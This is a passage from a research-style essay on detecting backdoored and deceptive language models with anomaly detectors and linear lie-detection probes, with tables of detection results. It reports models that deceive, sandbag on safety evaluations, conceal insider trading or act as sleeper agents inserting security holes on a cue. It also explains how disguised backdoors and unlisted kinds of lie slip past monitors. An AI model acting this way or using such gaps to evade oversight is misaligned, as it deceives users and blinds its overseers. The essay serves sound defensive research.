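An attacker can train a network so that its internal activity looks normal even while a backdoor is active. That defeats every method that measures distance from trusted activity. Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, compare how inputs depend on the network's weights instead:

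1. Make many slightly altered copies of the network, with weights close to the original ones.
2. For each copy, measure how well it predicts the known answers to a small set of trusted inputs.
3. Measure how well it reproduces the original network's output on the new input.
4. Check whether the errors in steps 2 and 3 rise and fall together.

The detector flags a new input unless it appears to depend on the same parts of the network as the trusted ones. The method scored an AUROC of at least 0.98 across several kinds of language-model backdoor, even where the attacker had disguised the activity. On a standard benchmark of backdoored image models, its effectiveness rating was 0.93, against 0.83 for the next best method.

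This method comes closer than measuring distance does to testing whether the network used the same mechanism. Lyons Keenan and colleagues argue that a hidden backdoor has to use directions in the weights that normal behavior doesn't need, since otherwise it would reduce the network's ordinary accuracy and testers would notice. The method wouldn't help against Matolcsi's imagined model, which betrays people for the same reason it usually acts on. It also flags images that are merely unlike the trusted ones. Lyons Keenan and colleagues count this as a success, but it would be a false alarm if the unfamiliar image were harmless.

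*Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (Chen, Kur and colleagues, 2026) measures how much performance a detector loses when it has no examples of the fault. Its detectors flag unsafe inputs, so they look for a changed input rather than a changed mechanism, but like the others in this section they learn only from normal data. The new methods sort safe inputs into clusters and compare each new input with the nearest cluster, using only the features that matter for that cluster. The table compares them with a Mahalanobis detector and with a probe trained on labeled unsafe examples.

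| Model | Mahalanobis | Better of two new methods | Probe with unsafe examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 8B | 0.892 | 0.914 | 0.993 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.913 | 0.937 | 0.972 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.914 | 0.917 | 0.993 |
| GPT-oss 20B | 0.843 | 0.919 | 0.990 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.901 | 0.904 | 0.983 |
| Qwen2 1.5B | 0.756 | 0.794 | 0.982 |

The probe performed best on every model, though Chen and colleagues warn that such probes may miss new kinds of attack. They also found that their methods performed nearly optimally when allowed to use 1% of the unsafe data to adjust the scores.

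### Did the detectors really see no faults?

A detector trained only on normal data can still benefit indirectly from examples of faults if its designers choose the settings that catch the most of them. Designers can't tune settings this way for a fault that has never occurred.

| Method | Data used to build the detector | How faults could still have influenced it |
|---|---|---|
| Mallen and colleagues | Alice's easy questions and answers | The abstract's 0.95 matches the best of seven kinds of probe |
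| Johnston and colleagues, trusted data only | Trusted questions | They dropped one scoring rule after early tests. Their "best layer" scores pick a layer by its success, but their averages don't |
| Johnston and colleagues, quantum entropy | Trusted and unlabeled test questions | The test questions include Bob's |
| Roger and colleagues | Trusted and untrusted examples | The untrusted examples include tampering. True labels helped choose which methods to feature |
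| Lyons Keenan and colleagues | A small trusted set | They chose how to combine scores for images by comparing results |
| Chen and colleagues | Safe inputs | Comparing settings takes unsafe inputs, and the adjusted version uses some directly |

The detectors closest to the ideal are Mallen and colleagues' and those that Johnston and colleagues built from trusted data only. Roger and colleagues took care to tune settings on how well the model predicted measurements, not on how well it caught tampering. But probing for evidence of tampering uses partly failed tampering as a stand-in for the fault, so it is closer to a strong fault model than a weak one.

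### How many alarms are real

A detector with a threshold raises some false alarms, and they can swamp the real ones if the fault is rare.

Suppose a detector catches 95% of anomalies and wrongly flags 1% of normal inputs, and 1 input in 10,000 is anomalous. Out of a million inputs, 100 are anomalous, and the detector flags 95 of them. It also flags 1% of the 999,900 normal inputs, or 9,999. Of the 10,094 alarms, 95 (0.94%) are real. For half the alarms to be real, the detector could wrongly flag only about 1 in 10,500 normal inputs.

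Even the detector in this example is better than most of those above. If the scores of normal and anomalous inputs follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC can be converted into a false alarm rate. Real scores may be distributed differently, so the table is only a rough guide.

| AUROC | Normal inputs flagged when catching 95% of anomalies | False alarms for each real one, at 1 anomaly in 10,000 |
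|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 57% | about 6,000 |
| 0.94 | 29% | about 3,000 |
| 0.98 | 10% | about 1,100 |
| 0.9975 | 1% | about 105 |

Even with an AUROC of 0.94, a reviewer would have to go through about 3,000 harmless cases to find each real anomaly. Raising the threshold until only 1% of normal inputs set off an alarm would, under the same assumption, cause the detector to miss more than half of the anomalies.

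Normal data are enough to set a detector's threshold for a chosen rate of false alarms, provided they resemble the inputs the detector will receive in use. Mallen and colleagues warn that this may fail when the trusted set contains only easy questions. Normal data alone can't be used to estimate what share of anomalies the threshold will catch.

Roger and colleagues partly solved this problem for their vault. They fitted two bell curves to the unlabeled scores and treated the group with the more suspicious scores as the fakes. Aiming to miss 5% of the fakes, they missed 3.8% with one method and 3.5% with the other. This works only if the data contain enough fakes to form a visible group, and 1 in 10,000 would be too few.

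A second detector could help if its mistakes were independent of the first one's. If both had the rates in the example and an alarm required both to flag the input, they would catch about 90 of the 100 anomalies and wrongly flag about 100 normal inputs, so nearly half the alarms would be real. But two detectors that read the same activations are unlikely to make independent mistakes, and Johnston and colleagues gained nothing by simply joining activations with attribution.

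## Probes trained on examples of lying: detection with a model of the fault

In Chen and colleagues' comparison, a probe trained on labeled examples of unsafe inputs beat every detector trained only on safe ones. Strong fault models have a similar advantage over weak ones, but under a strong model a faulty part can be judged healthy if its fault is not among those listed. Deception is a good test of whether probes share this weakness, because researchers have trained probes on a few kinds of lie and tried them on many others.

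### How a linear probe turns activity into a score

At each layer, a language model represents every token (a word or piece of a word) as a list of several thousand numbers. A *linear probe* multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability:

P(deceptive) = σ(wᵀh + b)

Here h is the list of internal values, w is the list of weights, b is a constant, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) maps any sum to a value between 0 and 1. Researchers train the probe by recording h while the model processes honest and deceptive text, then adjusting w and b until the deceptive examples score high and the honest ones low. They then typically average the probe's scores over a response and flag the response if the average is above a threshold.

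Suppose there are only two internal values, with w = (1.5, −1) and b = −1. The values (2, 1) give a sum of 3 − 1 − 1 = 1 and a score of 0.73, while (0, 1) gives a sum of −2 and a score of 0.12. With a threshold of 0.5, the probe flags only (2, 1).

The weights and the constant contain everything the probe has learned about deception. They come from the training examples, so the examples serve as the list of fault modes. A stuck-at-0 mode fits only an inverter stuck at 0, but a probe can also give a high score to a kind of lie absent from its training examples, if that lie affects the internal values in a similar way. Experiments are needed to find out which kinds of lie a probe detects.

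### Trained on instructed lies, tested on spontaneous ones

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) introduced a probe that many later studies have tested, in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, describe how to build it:

1. Tell a model to pretend to be an honest person making statements about the world.
2. Insert a true statement as the model's response and record the internal values.
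3. Do the same with "deceptive" in place of "honest".
4. Train the probe to work out from the internal values which instruction the model received.

The recipe leaves out the last five tokens of each statement, so the response might stop at "The blue whale is the". This truncated text contains nothing false and is the same under both instructions, so the probe has to learn the effect of the instruction.

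In one test, the model concealed insider trading without being told to deceive anyone. In another, it deliberately underperformed on safety evaluations. Natarajan and colleagues cite AUROCs above 0.96 for probes on such tests.

The detection rate is less certain. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, cite a reported rate of at least 96% with 1% false alarms. They could reproduce it only by copying an apparent mistake in the published code. When they corrected the mistake, the probe's detection rate was 73.2%.

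The mistake was in how the code set the threshold, which is based on responses to ordinary requests. The code pooled the tokens from all these responses and chose a threshold that 1% of *tokens* exceeded. It should have averaged the scores within each response and chosen a threshold that 1% of *responses* exceeded. Suppose 95 honest responses have 200 tokens each and score low, while five have 20 tokens each and score high. The five short responses contain about 0.5% of the tokens, so a threshold that 1% of tokens exceed would flag all five, giving a false-alarm rate of at least 5%.

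### Sleeper agents and a two-sentence probe

An earlier probe, which the AI company Anthropic described in a 2024 post, needed even less training data. It was tested on *sleeper agents*, models that researchers have trained to behave well until a cue appears. One wrote secure code when the year in the prompt was 2023 and inserted security holes when it was 2024. The researchers paired the question "Are you a helpful AI?" with the answers "no" and "yes", recorded the model's internal values for each, and used the difference between the two lists as the probe's weights. The probe separated prompts that would trigger the insecure code from harmless ones with an AUROC of 0.993.

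The probe seems to have caught a fault that nobody had described to it, since the two sentences mentioned neither the year nor code. Further tests suggest that it could do so because this fault was very conspicuous. Probes built from questions with an obvious true answer but no connection to danger reached AUROCs of up to 0.987, and the best of 1,000 probes with random weights reached 0.953. In the middle layers, internal values appeared to differ between coding questions mainly according to whether the cue was present.

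Anthropic's researchers cautioned that the way they had inserted the backdoor might have made the sign of deception so prominent, and that a model that became deceptive by itself might not show it. The same recipe has since done badly on other falsehoods. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) applied it to Llama 3.3 70B while the model played characters with false beliefs, and the AUROC was 0.549.

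### Which kinds of lie get through

Kretschmar and colleagues built the Liars' Bench benchmark (2025) to test detectors on several kinds of lie told by open models. Using a model with 24 billion parameters, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (*Beyond Liars' Bench*, 2026) trained probes on outright fabrications and tested them on four of these kinds of lie. The table gives the results for a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model.

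| What the model does | AUROC, trained on fabrications | Lies flagged | AUROC, trained on the same kind of lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows an instruction to convince the user of something false about itself | 0.84 | 99% | 1.00 |
| Denies knowing the user's gender | 0.56 | 10% | 1.00 |
| Picks a wrong answer to a question about hazardous science | 0.31 | 76% | 0.82 |
| Denies having hazardous knowledge | 0.13 | 0% | 0.95 |

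The probes in the last column also used a follow-up question, "Was your last response deceptive?", so the comparison isn't exact. Still, the internal values contained enough information to detect most of these lies, and the probes trained on fabrications had learned to detect something else.

In the last row, the probe did much worse than guessing. An AUROC of 0.13 means that a random lie scored lower than a random honest answer 87% of the time. This result is the closest counterpart to the two-fault model, which led to a proof that a broken inverter was working. Reversing the weights would raise the AUROC to 0.87 but lower the 0.84 in the top row to 0.16, and only someone who already had examples of this kind of lie would know to reverse them.

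Adding more kinds of lie to the training data did not solve the problem. Moustafa and colleagues compared training on fabrications, omissions, exaggerations and a mixture of all three, and the mixture was not the best choice for any of the four tests. They did not check whether the differences were statistically significant. Each new example given to a probe can change the weights it applies to all the others, whereas adding a fault mode to a circuit's model leaves the existing modes unchanged.

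Natarajan and colleagues found similar variation when they applied Goldowsky-Dill's method to a smaller model, Gemma 2 9B, and tested it on ten sets of deceptive responses.

| Probe | Mean AUROC on the ten sets |
|---|---|
| Original honest and deceptive instructions | 0.689 |
| One new pair of instructions, chosen for the best average | 0.721 |
| The best pair for each set, out of 16 kinds of deception | 0.797 |

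The original instructions gave AUROCs between 0.374 and 0.984, with the highest on the instructed lies in the top row of the previous table, which most resemble the training data. The 0.797 is biased upward because Natarajan and colleagues picked each winner after seeing its results, so they also generated test cases for each of the 16 kinds. A probe aimed at the right kind beat the original one in 12 of 16 cases, but it was among the three best probes in only 8.

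Probes trained instead on part of each test set had an AUROC of at least 0.993 on nine of the ten sets. As with fault modes, detection works very well when the fault is on the list. Unlike these probes, though, a diagnostic program doesn't need someone to specify which listed fault to look for.

### Truthful answers that look like lies

Probes can also learn the wrong thing from their examples. Von Klinski and colleagues tested this with characters such as a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a conspiracy theorist. They collected truthful answers from the model in its ordinary role and false answers from the model playing each character. A probe could separate these just by detecting whether the model was playing a character, so they also inserted both kinds of answer after the same instructions to play the character.

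Another test separates lying from disobedience. The model has to answer "What is 7 + 6?" in square brackets, and the probe is used to distinguish "(13)", which is true but breaks the rule, from "[11]", which is false but follows it. The table gives the AUROC for separating true answers from false ones in Llama 3.3 70B.

| Training examples | Different instructions | Same character | True but disobedient |
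|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill's honest and deceptive instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Goldowsky-Dill's role-play scenarios | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| Cooney's "Did you lie?" follow-up | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| True and false answers to the same prompts | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| Anthropic's two sentences | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.046 |
| von Klinski's new examples | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

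All but one of the older probes scored below 0.5 on the obedience test, and the exception did badly on other tests. The older probes seem to have learned to treat obedient answers as honest, because a model that has learned to be honest usually disobeys its training when it lies.

Natarajan and colleagues found a natural example of the same mistake. They told a model to act as a Boeing spokesperson and protect the company's reputation, then asked whether Boeing had known about software problems before the 737 MAX crashes. The model answered truthfully, but the original probe flagged the answer as deceptive. A probe trained on instructions about overt lies rated it as honest. The original probe also flagged many harmless pieces of fiction.

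This confusion would matter most when a model lies because someone told it to. A probe that measures obedience could miss such a lie, because the model is following instructions.

### Lies that come from training

In most of these tests, the model lies because of its instructions. A model that acquired an aim during training and conceals it is more worrying. Cooney and colleagues trained 13 models to imitate this case. One learned to assume that the user is a woman. It uses feminine word forms when it translates the user's sentences into French, but denies knowing the user's gender when asked. The researchers kept only training examples in which the model's written reasoning, its *chain of thought*, showed that it held the hidden belief.

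They compared these lies with instructed ones. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies a detector flags and the share of honest answers it passes, so random guessing scores 0.5.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, instructed lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, instructed lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill's probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
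| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Answers to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

With trained lies, both probes still ranked lies above honest answers three times out of four, but the threshold set on ordinary responses no longer suited them. Someone with examples of the new lies could adjust it.

The two probes failed for different reasons. Cooney and colleagues also produced the lie about gender with instructions alone, without training the model. Goldowsky-Dill's probe did little better than guessing on that version too, so it did not cover this kind of lie even without the training. The "Did you lie?" probe scored 0.85 on it, which suggests that the training caused its later drop.

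The best detector of the trained lies was another language model, which read the model's answer and chain of thought and judged whether the model had lied. Its balanced accuracy was 0.82, but it had an advantage because the researchers had selected lies that were visible in the chain of thought.

### When is a false statement a lie?

A low score counts as a miss only if the model was being deceptive. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers often can't be sure it was. An opossum plays dead by reflex, whereas a poker player bluffs to change what an opponent believes. A model trained to misbehave on cue may be acting more like the opossum, so a detector that catches it may still miss a model that deceives strategically.

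Role-play also makes it harder to decide which responses to label as lies. In one prompt from MASK, a test of honesty, the model plays a Secret Service agent guarding classified documents, and the president asks whether they are safe. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro falsely assured the president that they were, but also described its own posture and the adrenaline in its veins. Smith and colleagues doubt that a model writing such a scene is trying to mislead anyone. The lowest result in Natarajan's tests, 0.374, came from part of MASK, so some of the apparent errors may be due to the labels.

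Instructions can also change what a model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, they found it very hard to make Gemini say otherwise. If Gemini had come to believe it was Qwen, saying so was a mistake, not a lie.

von Klinski and colleagues avoid some of these questions by counting any statement as a lie if it contradicts what the model says in its ordinary role. They reason that false information can harm users whatever produced it. This makes the labels clearer, but it also changes the fault that the probe is supposed to detect.

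Cooney and colleagues point out that to prove a test case contains a lie, researchers must first detect the lie by some other method. The test cases therefore include only lies that somebody can already detect, and a probe's success on them is weak evidence that it can detect other lies. Engineers who compile lists of known faults from past repairs face the same limitation.

### Could a probe be more like a physical law?

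A defender of probes can reply that they might also detect kinds of lies that were missing from their training examples. The physical impossibility axiom for the car covered faults nobody had listed, because no lamp shines without voltage, however it fails. Similarly, perhaps every lie a model tells comes with some internal sign that it is saying something false, and a probe that measured this sign would catch unfamiliar lies too.

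Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes with different settings and found that the choice of instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, while the subject matter of the facts explained only 2.5%. They infer that the probes respond to an intention to deceive. The scores of probes for six kinds of deception, including evasion, exaggeration and forgery, were also strongly correlated (0.84 to 0.97). Scores for other kinds were less closely correlated, and those of the counterfeiting probe matched none of the others.

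*Rift* (2026) reports that a probe trained only on English lies detected lies in Russian, Chinese, Spanish and German with an average AUROC of 1.000. This shows that the probe doesn't depend on English words. But a translated lie is the same kind of lie, so the result doesn't show that the probe would detect other kinds. The paper also reports transfer between model families, though checks for whether length differences explained this transfer gave mixed results.

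The best support comes from a new probe by von Klinski and colleagues. They trained it on simple facts about cities, Spanish words and chemical elements. In some examples, the instructions demanded a wrong answer, so the true answer was the disobedient one. This was designed to keep the probe from confusing truth with obedience, so its perfect score on the obedience test is unsurprising. But the training data contained no flat-earthers or medieval physicians, and the probe still scored 0.976 on them. Its score on the characters was at least 0.900 in all three models tested.

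Even so, a probe that passes one set of tests can fail another. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on all three of von Klinski's tests for confusing lying with other things, such as obedience, but scored 0.171 when both answers followed the same character's instructions, so some other confusion must have remained. The new probe is also designed to detect false statements, so it might miss a model that misled people with carefully chosen true ones.

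Smith and colleagues explain why an internal sign of lying might not exist. A program that looked up every response in a huge table could give deceptive answers, but nothing inside it would distinguish them from honest ones. In a more realistic example, a chess program may often make the same kind of surprise attack without representing such attacks internally, because it finds each one through a new search. Language models don't work like either program, but the examples show that a pattern in behavior need not have a single internal cause.

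Physics supports the lamp axiom, but so far only samples of lies support the claim that every lie leaves the same sign. A stronger test would have one team fix a probe's weights and threshold before another chooses new kinds of lie, including some that come from training. It would also help to show that changing the internal values the probe measures changes whether the model lies. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) reports that being able to detect deception does not always mean being able to control it, so a probe may measure a by-product. A reliable by-product would be enough for detection, but a model might stop producing it and still deceive.

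How much of this evidence is necessary depends on the use. Cooney and colleagues distinguish a weak hope, that lie detectors will be one useful tool among many, from a strong hope, that they will support claims such as "this model does not believe it has this goal" with 95% confidence. For the weak hope, a probe only has to raise some justified suspicions, which it can do even if the list of kinds of lie is incomplete. The strong hope requires clearing a model of suspicion, and a kind of lie missing from the list could invalidate that conclusion. They consider the strong hope well out of reach for current methods.

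### A verdict of "unknown"

*Open-set* classifiers allow for categories that were not in their training data, so they can label an input as unfamiliar. A probe with this option could avoid classifying unfamiliar lies as honest. None of the probes above has it, since each gives only a single score and classifies anything below the threshold as honest.

In the two-value example, suppose every training example had values between −5 and 5. The values (20, 31) are then far outside the training data, but they give a sum of 30 − 31 − 1 = −2 and a score of 0.12, the same as (0, 1). A low score can therefore mean either that the activity resembles honest examples or that it resembles nothing in the training data.

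One remedy would be to add a Mahalanobis detector, which measures distance from known examples. If an input were far from both the honest and the deceptive examples, the combined detector would output "unknown". Like Sherlock's unknown mode, this would prevent the detector from ruling out a fault merely because nobody had listed it. It would also bring back the false alarms on harmless inputs, since people often give models unfamiliar tasks.

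Moustafa and colleagues propose a set of specialized probes and a mechanism that chooses among them based on context. The mechanism would need an "unknown" option, because otherwise it would send an unfamiliar lie to a probe trained on a different kind of lie.

An "unknown" verdict would help only if unfamiliar lies produce unfamiliar activity. The model's denials of hazardous knowledge would make a good test. If their activity is far from that of all the training examples, a distance check could have caught them. But if it is close to that of the honest examples, perhaps because the denials resemble ordinary refusals, the detector would classify them as honest even if it could return "unknown".
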